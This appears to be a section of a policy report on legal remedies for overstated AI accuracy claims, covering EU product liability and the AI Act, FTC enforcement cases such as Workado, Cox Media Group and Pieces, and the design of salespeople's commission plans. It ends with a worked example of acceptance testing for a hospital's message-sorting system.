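A case closer to the selling of AI began on 1 May 2026. Antonyous Henin survived a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, in which a 17-year-old killed a fellow student. The school's gun detection software gave no alert before the shooting started. It came from Omnilert, whose system also mistook a bag of crisps for a weapon in Baltimore County. Omnilert says the gunman wasn't close enough to the cameras. According to Security Business' *AI Gun Detection on Trial* (2026), Henin is suing both Omnilert and the company that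 installed the system, partly over marketing that promised "unparalleled reliability" and the detection of guns "before a shot is fired".

"Unparalleled reliability" sounds like puffery, while "before a shot is fired" describes what the product is supposed to do. Henin's larger problem is that the school district was the customer. A pupil gets no warranty from a contract between a district and a vendor, and probably never read the website. Henin has therefore also sued over the product itself, alleging that its design was defective and that Omnilert failed to warn the schools about its limits. No court has reported a decision on those claims. In an earlier case, *Taylor v. Intuitive*, Washington's Supreme Court held that the maker of a surgical robot had to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. Henin wants a court to recognise a similar duty.

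Customers have also begun to sue. In July 2026 a California business owner accused OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT's ability to give reliable business and legal advice, according to Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026). But none of the rulings from 2025 and 2026 described here awarded damages to an organisation because an AI system was less accurate than a salesperson had promised. Such disputes may be ending in private settlements or refunds, and vendors' contracts may also be shielding them from liability.

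### How a pitch changes what the product is

Sales claims can also determine which rules a product must follow before anyone uses it. Article 3(12) of the EU's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider, normally the vendor, intends for it. The evidence for this includes the instructions, technical documents and "promotional or sales materials and statements". In the US, the FDA can similarly infer a medical device's intended use from advertising and from what the company's representatives say or write.

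A note-taking tool that listens to a doctor's appointments and drafts the record is office software, and probably not a medical device, if the vendor supplies it only for that purpose. But if the salesperson's slides tell clinics that it "catches the diagnoses you miss", its intended purpose now includes diagnosis, even though the program is the same. In the EU, that would probably make it a medical device and require an outside body to assess it before sale. Saying in the instructions that the tool isn't for diagnosis wouldn't be enough to avoid this, because the slides also help determine its intended purpose.

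In the United States, the outcome would depend on how the tool made its suggestions. Federal law exempts some software that advises doctors, if they can check the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. A tool that lists the patient's symptoms beside each suggestion might qualify, but one that gives only a diagnosis based on the sound of a cough would not. In either place, a regulator is much more likely to act on slides shown to every clinic than on one salesperson's casual remark.

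The AI Act would add duties for the diagnostic tool, but not soon. Its rules for high-risk systems include requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight, and vendors must state accuracy figures in the instructions. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

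The listed fields include sorting emergency patients by urgency, which matters for the hospital that buys software to answer billing questions and later lets it sort messages. If the hospital makes that change on its own, it can take over the vendor's duties under the Act, because it has given the system a new, high-risk purpose. If the vendor's salesperson proposed the change in an email, the hospital can argue that the new purpose was the vendor's, so it has reason to keep the email. A vendor that pays its salespeople based on usage also has reason to train them in what they may suggest, since one new use could turn an unregulated product into a high-risk one.

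### What changes for software in the EU

An injured patient who has no contract with the vendor has to rely on product liability law. Since 1985, EU law has made manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, even if they took every care, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, defines software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. EU countries must apply the new rules from 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*).

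The rules cover products that reach the market after that date. Older software stays under the old law unless an update changes it substantially, which makes it a new product. Vendors often replace the models inside their systems, so much of the AI now in use could come under the new rules within a year or two.

Under the directive, only people, not organisations, can have a claim, though an insurer that has paid for someone's treatment may be able to take over that person's claim. People can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not for discrimination or purely financial losses. According to *Agents IA* (2026), from the French site ActuIA, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money.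 The maker of a defective model inside the product can also be liable.

A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect, and courts must consider how the vendor presented it. Boasting can therefore raise the standard a product has to meet. Warnings do less to lower it, because a vendor can't make an unsafe product acceptable by listing everything that might go wrong. If the product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, as with a smoke alarm or a weapons scanner, a court must also consider its failure to do so.

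It's less clear how much private sales talk counts, because the test is what the public at large may expect, and the public doesn't see the slides a salesperson shows a purchasing department. Claims on a vendor's website are safer evidence, but even a private email can help a patient show that the vendor foresaw a particular use.

The directive also makes cases easier to prove. A patient who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and if the vendor doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, unless the vendor proves otherwise, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. In the clinic example, the slides make the note-taking tool a medical device and the vendor has skipped the assessment that devices need, so a patient whose cancer was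 missed could start the case with the tool presumed defective.

The European Commission proposed a second law, on cases where someone was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law, while the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak as saying that when a phone charger explodes, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages". The Product Liability Directive already does that for AI that injures people. The better argument for another law is that the directive doesn't cover the losses of people like Mobley.

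### A claim from start to finish

Suppose a hospital in the EU buys a message-sorting system in 2027 for €500,000 a year. The salesperson says it catches 98% of emergencies in the hospital's records, but nobody has tested that claim. A man writes to ask about parking and mentions chest pain in the last line. The system files the message as routine, and he has a heart attack the next day. He survives but can't return to work, and his losses come to €800,000.

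The patient sues the vendor, which has to disclose test results showing that the system misses 15% of emergencies. This makes his case much stronger, because one missed message alone might not have proved a defect. A system that missed only 2% of emergencies could be safer than the nurses it replaced. He must also show that a nurse who had read the message would have got him to treatment in time, though the court can relax that requirement if the technical evidence makes it too difficult for him to prove.

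The cap in the vendor's contract with the hospital doesn't limit what the vendor owes an injured person. Nor can the vendor reduce the patient's compensation by blaming the hospital for no longer having nurses check the messages. A few weeks of testing on old messages would have revealed the defect, so the vendor would struggle to argue that science wasn't advanced enough to find it. Its best argument is probably that a man with chest pain should have called an ambulance, since a court may reduce compensation for the patient's own fault. Suppose this fails too, and the vendor pays the full €800,000.

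National law may let the vendor recover a share from anyone else who was at fault, and a court might set the hospital's share at 40%, or €320,000. The hospital has also spent €300,000 searching its records for other missed emergencies and going back to its old process. It can't claim that money under the directive because it is an organisation, so it has to rely on its contract, which may not include the 98% figure.

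The table shows who bears the total loss of €1.1 million, excluding legal costs. It assumes that courts enforce the contract, the cap is one year's fees, and the hospital can't prove fraud.

| | Patient | Hospital | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract doesn't mention accuracy | €0 | €620,000 | €480,000 |
| The vendor promised 98% in the contract | €0 | €120,000 | €980,000 |
| The hospital agreed to cover patients' claims | €0 | €1,100,000 | €0 |

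In the second row, the cap limits the hospital's recovery to €500,000 of its €620,000. In the third, the hospital has signed an indemnity, a promise to reimburse the vendor if patients sue. The directive protects patients, but not hospitals, from such contract terms, so a vendor with enough bargaining power can still pass the whole cost to its customer.

All three rows also depend on somebody connecting the heart attack with the message. If nobody does, the patient bears the €800,000 loss and the hospital doesn't know that it has a problem. If patients traced one injury in ten to the system, the vendor would pay an average of €48,000 per injury on the terms in the first row, or 6% of the patient's loss.

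## Government action against unsupported AI claims

A government agency can act against a misleading claim without waiting for an injured patient or a customer who can afford to sue. The argument about sales pay implies that selling itself needs rules, and the most established rule of that kind covers what sellers claim. In the United States, a seller must have evidence for a factual claim before making it, a requirement called substantiation. If an account executive tells the hospital that the message-sorting system is "98% accurate on your records" and nobody has tested it on those records, the vendor has broken the rule, even if a later test gives exactly 98%.

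### What counts as deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the FTC has used the same test for deception since 1983. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the test's three parts. The seller must have said, left out or done something likely to mislead. The customer must be acting reasonably in the circumstances. The misleading point must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the customer buys or does. A seller who quotes a figure implies that there are grounds for it, so a figure without evidence can count as deceptive even if nobody proves it wrong.

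The FTC's case is much easier to prove than fraud. The agency doesn't have to show that any particular customer was fooled, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes, and the seller's motive is irrelevant. Disclaimers also protect the seller less. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) describes it as settled law that a disclaimer buried in the terms of service doesn't undo a prominent claim. So a vendor could defeat the hospital in court because its salesperson honestly believed the 98% figure and the contract disclaimed it, but it might still lose to the FTC.

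How much evidence a vendor needs depends on the claim. The FTC considers what would happen if the claim were false, what better evidence would cost, and how much evidence experts in the field would expect. A vendor therefore needs more evidence to say that its system catches emergencies than to say that it answers questions about parking. A vendor that says "tests show" must have those tests.

Section 5 also protects organisations as buyers. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counted 13 FTC cases about exaggerated AI claims between 2024 and May 2026, and seven of the last eight involved claims made to other businesses. When a seller addresses a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim. This standard can work against sophisticated buyers. A hospital with its own data scientists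 might be expected to know that a benchmark score is weak evidence of how a product will perform on its patients, while a florist buying advertising would not be expected to have that kind of expertise.

### Workado's 98%

Workado sold subscriptions to a tool that judged whether a person or an AI had written a piece of text. Its customers included marketers and students, and the company advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), testing showed that the underlying model correctly classified only about 53% of non-academic AI-written text, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

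Workado had told customers that the tool was trained on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia. The FTC complaint alleged that the model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, and that Workado had neither built nor trained it. Workado's customers were mostly checking marketing copy, so evidence about abstracts couldn't support the 98% claim, though the figure may have been roughly right for abstracts.

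A vendor isn't entitled to advertise an accuracy figure it hasn't checked, even if it built its product on another company's model, which is the excuse some vendors gave to local governments.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC made the order final in August 2025. Workado may not claim that its detectors are effective unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim, and it must keep that evidence. As proposed, the order also required Workado to describe the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. A hospital would benefit if every AI vendor had to do that, because its staff could read about the tests before meeting the salesperson. But the order didn't require Workado to pay anything, as Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) points out.

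### CMG and its suppliers

From 2023 to mid-2024, Cox Media Group (CMG) sold small businesses a service called Active Listening, which supposedly used AI to pick up conversations through phones, televisions and smart speakers and target ads at local people who had mentioned something relevant. Frankfurt Kurnit's *The FTC's Active Listening Settlements* (2026) quotes CMG's invitation to "Know What They're Talking About". In May 2026 the FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that CMG and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup.

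A small business had almost no way to discover this, because it could see how many customers came in but not whether anyone had overheard those customers talking about a new kitchen. CMG agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two agreed to pay $25,000 each to compensate CMG's customers.

The two smaller firms faced an additional charge of providing the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. They had supplied CMG with marketing material, sales pitches and answers to customers' questions that misled the businesses CMG was selling to. A company that writes a reseller's slides can be liable for misleading claims in them, even if it never meets the customer. This part of the case could matter more than the false claims about microphones, because many AI products reach hospitals through resellers and cloud companies.

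The FTC made the orders final in August 2026, and they last 20 years. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) describes terms that closely regulate the companies' sales work. For any claim the orders cover, the companies must keep tests or analyses that contradict it for at least five years. They must also give a copy of the order to managers and agents involved in sales work. FTC staff may pose as customers without warning, one of the few ways a regulator can find out what salespeople say in a meeting.

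Active Listening didn't exist, so the FTC never had to decide how accurate a real product was. That question came up in Texas.

### The error rate that Pieces gave hospitals

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells generative AI that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals had been giving it patient data in real time. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (a hallucination is something the AI makes up) of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024 Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, announced a settlement with the company under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. His office had found that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals.

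Pieces denied that it had misrepresented anything, and it paid no penalty. It agreed that for five years it would either explain how it defined and calculated any such figure it advertised or have an independent auditor check the figure. It also had to tell customers about harmful uses of its products that it knew or reasonably should have known about.

The figure would have been very hard to establish by direct checking. To be 95% confident that fewer than one summary in 100,000 contains a severe error, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, this would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. A vendor can reach a similar figure more easily by defining "severe" narrowly, or by counting only the errors left after its own staff have corrected the rest. A hospital that knew how the errors were counted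 could ask whether the vendor's staff would make the same corrections at night and on weekends.

Of the three cases, Pieces is the closest to premature deployment, because the claim was about an error rate, the buyers were hospitals and the product handled patients' records. But Paxton didn't publicly identify an injured patient, and the case didn't concern how Pieces paid its salespeople. It also establishes less than a court judgment would, because the evidence was never tested at trial. Still, Paxton obtained promises about the company's accuracy figures without having to show that anyone had been hurt.

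### Can the FTC let customers out of a contract?

The FTC's 2024 settlement with Evolv, which makes weapons scanners, required the company to tell some schools that they could cancel their contracts and owe nothing more. A ban on future false claims alone would not have helped schools that had already signed four-year contracts. A school that cancelled a four-year, $280,000 lease halfway through would save $140,000.

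Melissa Holyoak, then an FTC commissioner, supported the case but argued that the FTC lacked the power to impose this remedy (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2024). The FTC had brought the case under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a court for an injunction. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Section 13(b) doesn't allow the agency to recover money for customers. A different provision, Section 19, expressly mentions cancelling and rewriting contracts. Evolv's contracts gave schools no right to cancel, so in Holyoak's view the settlement rewrote them and gave the schools what amounted to a refund.

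Andrew Ferguson, then a fellow commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, disagreed. He thought that Evolv was still benefiting from contracts it had won through misrepresentation, and that an injunction could stop it from doing so. Holyoak replied with the example of a dealer who tricks a car buyer into buying an extended warranty and a service contract. Under Ferguson's reasoning, the FTC could undo that purchase with an injunction. Holyoak doubted that the Supreme Court would accept this.

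*AMG* doesn't clearly settle the disagreement. It concerned money that customers had already paid, while this remedy would excuse the schools from future payments, which looks more like the forward-looking relief an injunction provides. But Holyoak had a good point about the wording, because Congress mentioned contracts in one provision and not in the other. No court had to decide the question because Evolv agreed to the terms. The next vendor might refuse, and the FTC would then have to defend the remedy in court, where judges have already ruled once that it went too far.

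### Why the threat is weak

The legal route that does let the FTC obtain money is slow. DLA Piper explains that if CMG hadn't settled, the FTC would have had to win a final order in its own administrative proceedings and then bring a second case in federal court. There it would also have had to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, which involves some of the same difficulty as proving fraud. The administrative step has also become less certain. In March 2026, PPC Land reports, a federal appeals court threw out an order that the FTC had issued against the software company Intuit through its administrative proceedings.

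Suppose a vendor earns $5 million from customers who relied on a false accuracy figure, and there is a 5% chance that the FTC will bring a case that ends in a $930,000 payment, as the CMG case did. The expected payment is $46,500, less than 1% of what the vendor earned. (The earnings and the 5% chance are invented, and legal bills and bad publicity could cost far more.) Penalties can be much larger for a company already under an order, because each violation can cost it up to $53,088. If it repeated the false figure to 100 customers and a court treated each repetition as a separate violation, it could owe $5.3 million.

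Even then, the company pays the penalty, not the account executive who used the figure. The penalty affects salespeople only if managers respond by checking their claims or changing their pay.

The FTC also acts after the sale, often long after. CMG had largely stopped selling Active Listening by mid-2024, two years before the final orders. For a product that sorts emergencies, a similar delay could mean two years of missed messages. Enforcement may protect hospitals that buy later, but only if their staff or vendors hear about the case.

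The rule also does not require vendors to measure their error rates, so a cautious vendor can comply by removing the accuracy figure from its advertising. The ban on misleading omissions helps a little, since a vendor that advertises its average accuracy while hiding a much worse result on emergencies may be telling a half-truth. But a vendor that has never tested its system on emergencies has no such result to disclose.

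### The cancelled order against Rytr

Later commissioners can also cancel an FTC order. In 2024 the agency reached a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson dissented, joined by Holyoak, arguing that the FTC shouldn't penalise a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on the FTC to reconsider orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC cancelled the Rytr order. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the agency concluded that the original case hadn't met the legal requirements of Section 5.

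The decision did limited damage to the rule on claims, because the FTC hadn't penalised Rytr for exaggerating how well its product worked. According to DLA Piper, the FTC's cancellation order criticised the breadth of the "means and instrumentalities" charge but accepted its traditional use against companies that supply deceptive sales material. Five months later, the FTC used the charge that way against CMG's suppliers. Under Ferguson, the FTC has evidently been willing to pursue false claims about AI while leaving developers alone when others misuse their tools.

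### The proposed statement on accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which President Trump had ordered it to write the previous December. Most of the draft concerns companies that secretly steer their systems' answers towards goals users wouldn't expect, especially ideological ones. It also argues that federal law overrides state laws that require such steering, with Colorado's AI law as the main example.

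A footnote on ordinary mistakes is the important part of the FTC's proposed policy for sales. The FTC doesn't think that errors caused by the limits of the technology break the law "in and of themselves", but misrepresenting how likely they are may do so. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) concludes that overstating a system's accuracy could be deceptive. Under this policy alone, a vendor whose system misses 15% of emergencies could lawfully sell it to a hospital if it disclosed that rate, but would risk an FTC case if it claimed 2%. The policy covers misstated performance and leaves the hospital to decide whether a 15% miss rate is acceptable.

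Sayyed supports the footnote and would like the FTC to expand it. In a comment published by the think tank TechFreedom, he criticizes the theory in the rest of the document, which is that slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" imply a promise to give the best possible answer. Sayyed considers these slogans puffery. The draft also relies on a figure that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. Sayyed argues that this shows people rely on AI, but not what they think its developers designed it to do. He argues that because the FTC demands evidence from advertisers, it should have better evidence of its own, such as surveys of what customers understood.

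*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), by those two campaign groups and EFF, asks the FTC to withdraw the draft altogether. The three groups argue that the draft would violate the constitutional right to free speech by making a government agency the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. They compare this to ordering newspapers to change their editorial practices or carry a disclaimer. They also argue that no single measure of accuracy makes sense for a chatbot that can discuss anything.

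These objections are strong against a policy on political bias but weak against a rule on error rates. The same groups accept that the FTC has authority over AI companies' marketing claims. They also say that accuracy is easy to understand for some tools, such as those that classify medical cases with known correct answers. The message-sorting system is similar, because the hospital can usually find out later which messages were emergencies.

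Lawyers have raised more practical doubts. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that critics are likely to object that terms such as "accuracy" and "best output" are undefined, and that a company adapting someone else's model could face enforcement over features it can't control. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026) calls a policy statement the least binding tool the FTC has. The agency took comments until 31 July and doesn't appear to have adopted a final version since. It has little need of a final version to act against a company that advertises a false error rate, because the 1983 test already covers such claims.

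### Rules in Europe and Britain

European law distinguishes more sharply between consumers and business buyers. The EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices protects only individuals acting outside their work. Business buyers rely on a 2006 directive on misleading advertising, which defines advertising broadly enough to include a salesperson's slides. A court or regulator can demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the vendor doesn't produce enough.

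That is close to the American rule but slightly weaker, because the directive doesn't say that the vendor must have had the evidence when it made the claim. A vendor that guessed 98% and happened to get 98% in a later test could win in Europe but lose in America. Each EU country chooses how to enforce the directive. In Germany, competitors and trade associations bring most cases, so a false claim may go unchallenged if no rival hears it.

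In Britain, misleading advertising aimed at businesses can be a crime under regulations from 2008. The advertising industry's code is the closest British equivalent to the FTC's approach. It requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them, and it protects business readers too. But the Advertising Standards Authority, which applies the code, can't fine anyone, and it deals mainly with published marketing, not with what a salesperson tells a hospital in a meeting.

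The Competition and Markets Authority has Britain's strongest power against unsupported AI claims. Since April 2025, it has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. The breach has to harm consumers, whom the law defines as individuals. The law therefore protects a patient who buys a symptom-checking app because of a false accuracy figure, but generally not a hospital that buys a system for 100,000 patients because of the same figure.

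## Rules on sales pay and terms of purchase

A salesperson who uses a false accuracy figure has usually collected the commission by the time a regulator or court penalises the vendor for it. Regulators and employers in other industries have tried to change sales pay. A buyer can't do that, but it can change when it pays the vendor and what the vendor must do to be paid.

### Sales bonuses at British financial firms

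Payment protection insurance (PPI) was supposed to cover a borrower's repayments after illness or redundancy. British banks sold it to many people who didn't need it or could never have claimed on it, and eventually paid about £38 billion in compensation. At one firm, sales staff could double their salary with bonuses for selling loans and PPI, but they earned no bonus unless at least half of their customers bought PPI.

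That example comes from *Risks to customers from financial incentives* (2013), guidance from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then regulated British finance. The FSA had examined sales pay at 22 firms and found features that made misselling more likely at 20 of them. Eleven of those 20 weren't controlling the risk properly.

The worst feature was the retrospective accelerator, under which a salesperson who passes a target earns a higher rate on every sale in the period, including those already made. At one firm it could multiply a bonus by eight. Under the $2 million plan, a salesperson who has sold $1.8 million earns $80,000 on the hospital's contract. A retrospective accelerator would also double the commission on the first $1.8 million, so the salesperson would earn $280,000 by signing the same contract. A salesperson who expects to lose $200,000 from an unsuitable sale (*ρ*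 in the cut-off rule) would then gain by selling to any hospital that would sign. The FSA thought it very unlikely that any firm could control this risk, but it didn't ban the practice.

Many firms had tried to reward good selling as well as sales volume, and some had done it badly. One withheld bonuses from staff who fell short on a points system, which had so many categories that someone could give wrong advice any number of times and still qualify. Another doubled the monthly bonus of anyone who made no more than one mistake, whether that mistake was misspelling a name or concealing a drawback. A third punished bad advice by cancelling the quarterly bonus, but left the larger monthly bonuses untouched.

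In *Risks to customers from financial incentives* (2014), the FSA's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reported that all of the largest retail banks had replaced or substantially revised their schemes. Three of the banks had cut the direct link to sales in some or all of theirs. More than 400 other firms described nearly 800 schemes. They had removed or weakened a risky feature in about a third of the schemes that had one. The FCA estimated that one in ten firms with sales teams still had risky features and wasn't managing them properly.

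This is good evidence that a regulator can change pay plans within a couple of years without writing new rules. It is much weaker evidence that customers benefited, because the FCA counted features of pay schemes rather than unsuitable sales. Banks were also paying out billions over PPI, which gave them their own reasons to change. The FCA worried that managers would replace bonuses with sales targets. A salesperson on a flat salary who expects to lose the job after two bad quarters has much the same reason to hurry the hospital as one on commission.

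The FCA could demand to see these plans because it licenses financial firms. No agency licenses companies that sell AI to hospitals, so a similar review would need a new law or the vendors' consent. Vendors could adopt some of the monitoring on their own. One British firm looked closely at what staff had sold in the weeks before they narrowly reached or missed a target. The FCA's *Risks to customers from financial incentives*, a web page for firms, suggests phoning a sample of customers to find out what they understood about the product. An AI vendor could phone hospitals that signed in the last week of December and ask what the account executive had told them about errors.

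### Companies that changed their own sales pay

Since June 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest has required brokers who advise the public to eliminate time-limited contests, quotas and bonuses for selling particular securities or types of security. Brokers may still earn commission and have quotas for their total sales. A similar rule for AI would stop a vendor from offering a holiday to whoever sold the most AI agents by 31 December, but it wouldn't affect the $2 million quota or its accelerator. It would also matter less in AI, because a broker chooses among thousands of securities, while an account executive at a start-up may have only one product to sell. The ban's effect on investors is hard to isolate, because the same regulation introduced a general duty to act in the customer's best interest.

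Wells Fargo went further and abolished product sales goals in its branches on 1 October 2016. The month before, it had agreed to pay $185 million because branch staff, under pressure to meet sales goals, had opened as many as two million accounts that customers might not have authorised. In October, customers opened 44% fewer current accounts than a year earlier. The drop doesn't show how much ending the goals reduced sales, because the scandal must have put many people off and some of the earlier accounts were unwanted.

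The drug company GSK removed individual sales targets for its American sales representatives in 2011 and later did the same worldwide. It instead based bonuses on product knowledge, quality of service and the overall performance of the business. In 2019 it brought individual targets back for some sales staff. If only one company drops these targets, it risks losing its best salespeople to competitors that pay them for every sale, which is an argument for a rule that covers the whole industry.

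In 2022 Microsoft decided to reward sales staff for lowering customers' cloud bills, which is the nearest precedent in software. Evans reports that customers were trying to get more for less money, and that their savings had contributed to swings in Microsoft's cloud revenue. But Microsoft was trying to keep customers during an economic squeeze, and by 2025 its salespeople had growth targets for AI products.

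### Car dealers who got their bonuses in advance

All of these changes came with scandals, other reforms or an economic squeeze, so none of them isolates the effect of pay. *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank, 2025) reports a randomised experiment that did. It tested the popular idea in behavioural economics that a salesperson who might have to return a bonus should work harder than one who hopes to earn it, because people usually dislike losing money more than they like gaining the same amount.

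A car manufacturer gave each of its American dealers a monthly sales target for each of two groups of models. Dealers who beat a target by 10% earned a bonus of $700 or $800 for every car in that group sold that month, an arrangement called a retrospective accelerator. For a typical dealer, the sale that reached this threshold was worth $22,300 in bonuses in the first group and $12,000 in the second. The manufacturer wanted to start paying all dealers their bonuses in advance, but researchers persuaded it to run a trial first. Of the 1,227 dealers in the programme, 294 volunteered. From May 2017, 140 of them received the bonuses at the start of each month and had to return whatever they hadn't earned by the end. The other 154 continued to receive the same bonuses after each month ended.

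Over four months, prepayment cut sales by an estimated 2.31 cars per dealer per month. Miller (2024), in *Research reveals claw-back bonus schemes can lead to big losses*, puts the loss at about 5% of sales and more than $45 million in revenue. Using a second method, Pierce and colleagues estimated a 3.8% drop. Neither estimate is conclusive, since a difference this large would occur about one time in 12 if prepayment had no effect. But the results don't support the manufacturer's hope that sales would rise.

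Dealers most likely focused on earning the larger bonus and neglected the smaller one. Sales fell for the models with the smaller bonus. For the models with the larger bonus, average sales hardly changed, but fewer dealers finished the month just short of the target. Some passed it, while others fell further behind and seem to have switched their attention to the models with the smaller bonus. Like the teachers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, dealers took some of their extra effort on one task from another.

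Other experiments also suggest that prepayment does less than its supporters hoped. *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity* (Ferraro and Tracy, 2022) combined earlier studies and found a moderate gain in laboratories (0.33 standard deviations) but almost none in real workplaces (0.02). One exception is *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Framing* (Fryer, Levitt and colleagues, 2022), in which teachers received bonuses that they had to repay if their pupils didn't improve enough. Maths results rose by 0.124 standard deviations overall, with a large effect in the first round of the experiment and none in the second.

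AI vendors that pay commission at signature and recover it after a cancellation are using the same design. The experiment can't show whether a clawback reduces misselling, because it measured the number of cars sold and not whether they suited the buyers. It does show that people who might have to return money look for the easiest way to keep it. An account executive whose hospital client is thinking of cancelling might get the vendor's engineers to fix the system, or might take the hospital's managers to lunch until the clawback period ends.

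### Paying commission after the system passes a test

The vendor could instead withhold part of the commission until the system passes an acceptance test, which is a trial on the hospital's own messages with agreed pass marks. Without such a test, the cut-off is 50% for a salesperson past quota with a $100,000 commission and *ρ* at $200,000.

Suppose the vendor pays half at signature and half after the test. The salesperson gets $50,000 for certain and another $50,000 with probability *q*, the chance that the system suits the hospital, but loses $200,000 with probability 1 − *q*. The sale is worth making when

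50,000 + 50,000*q* − 200,000(1 − *q*) ≥ 0,

which means when *q* is at least 60%. If the vendor holds back the whole $100,000, the condition becomes

100,000*q* − 200,000(1 − *q*) ≥ 0,

and the cut-off rises to about 67%. In general, if *b* is the commission and *d* is the share held back, the cut-off is

*q* ≥ 1 − *b*/(*ρ* + *db*).

Holding money back therefore has the same effect as adding that amount to the loss the salesperson expects from an unsuitable sale.

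These figures assume that suitable systems always pass the test and unsuitable ones always fail. They also assume that the salesperson doesn't mind waiting for the money, expects to still be at the company when it arrives, and can't influence the result. The $200,000 must not already include a clawback of the same commission, because that would count it twice. The vendor must also leave the rest of the pay plan unchanged.

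The benefit shrinks quickly when these assumptions fail. If half of the unsuitable systems pass, holding back the whole commission gives a cut-off of 60% instead of 67%. If the vendor raises the commission to $120,000 to make up for the wait, the cut-off is 62.5%. If the vendor decides that losing the commission is punishment enough and relaxes its other penalties, so that *ρ* falls to $100,000, the cut-off returns to 50%.

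Removing the accelerator would do more. At the ordinary 10% rate, the salesperson earns $50,000 on the contract, and the cut-off is 75% in both December and January, even if the vendor pays the full commission at signature. With the accelerator in place and all commission held back, the cut-off is 67% in December for a salesperson who is past quota and 80% in January, so the advice could still depend on the date. But a vendor that removes the accelerator loses some selling effort and probably some good salespeople.

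The salesperson can also manipulate the test. The easiest way is to negotiate a low pass mark or a test of average accuracy, which hides missed emergencies. The salesperson might also propose testing the product on billing questions in English, then suggest using it for urgent messages in Spanish once the commission has been paid. Many software contracts treat a product as accepted if the customer doesn't object within a set number of days, so it could be accepted without passing the test if the hospital's project manager is on holiday.

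The date on which the sale counts towards quota also matters. If it counts at signature, the rush to sign in December remains. If it counts when the system passes, the salesperson cares less about the signature and presses the hospital to finish testing by 31 December. That is probably worse for patients, since a hurried test can do more harm than a hurried signature. The vendor could avoid both kinds of rush by replacing the annual count with an average over the previous 12 months, which the FSA listed among designs that may reduce risk.

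### Terms a hospital can write into its contract

A hospital can't rewrite the vendor's pay plan, but it can delay when a sale counts towards a salesperson's quota by making the contract binding only after the system passes testing. Until then, the vendor has no firm sale to count.

The hospital should run the test itself, on messages the vendor hasn't seen, and put the pass mark in the contract. Suppose it tests the system on 300 past emergencies and allows at most ten misses. A system that misses 2% of emergencies would pass about 96% of the time, while one that misses 5%, like the nurses in the earlier example, would pass about 11% of the time. One that misses 15% would almost certainly fail. If the contract allowed no misses, the 2% system would fail more than 99% of the time, and the hospital would reject a product that was better than its nurses. The hospital also needs a limit on false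 alarms, because a system that marked every message as urgent would never miss an emergency.

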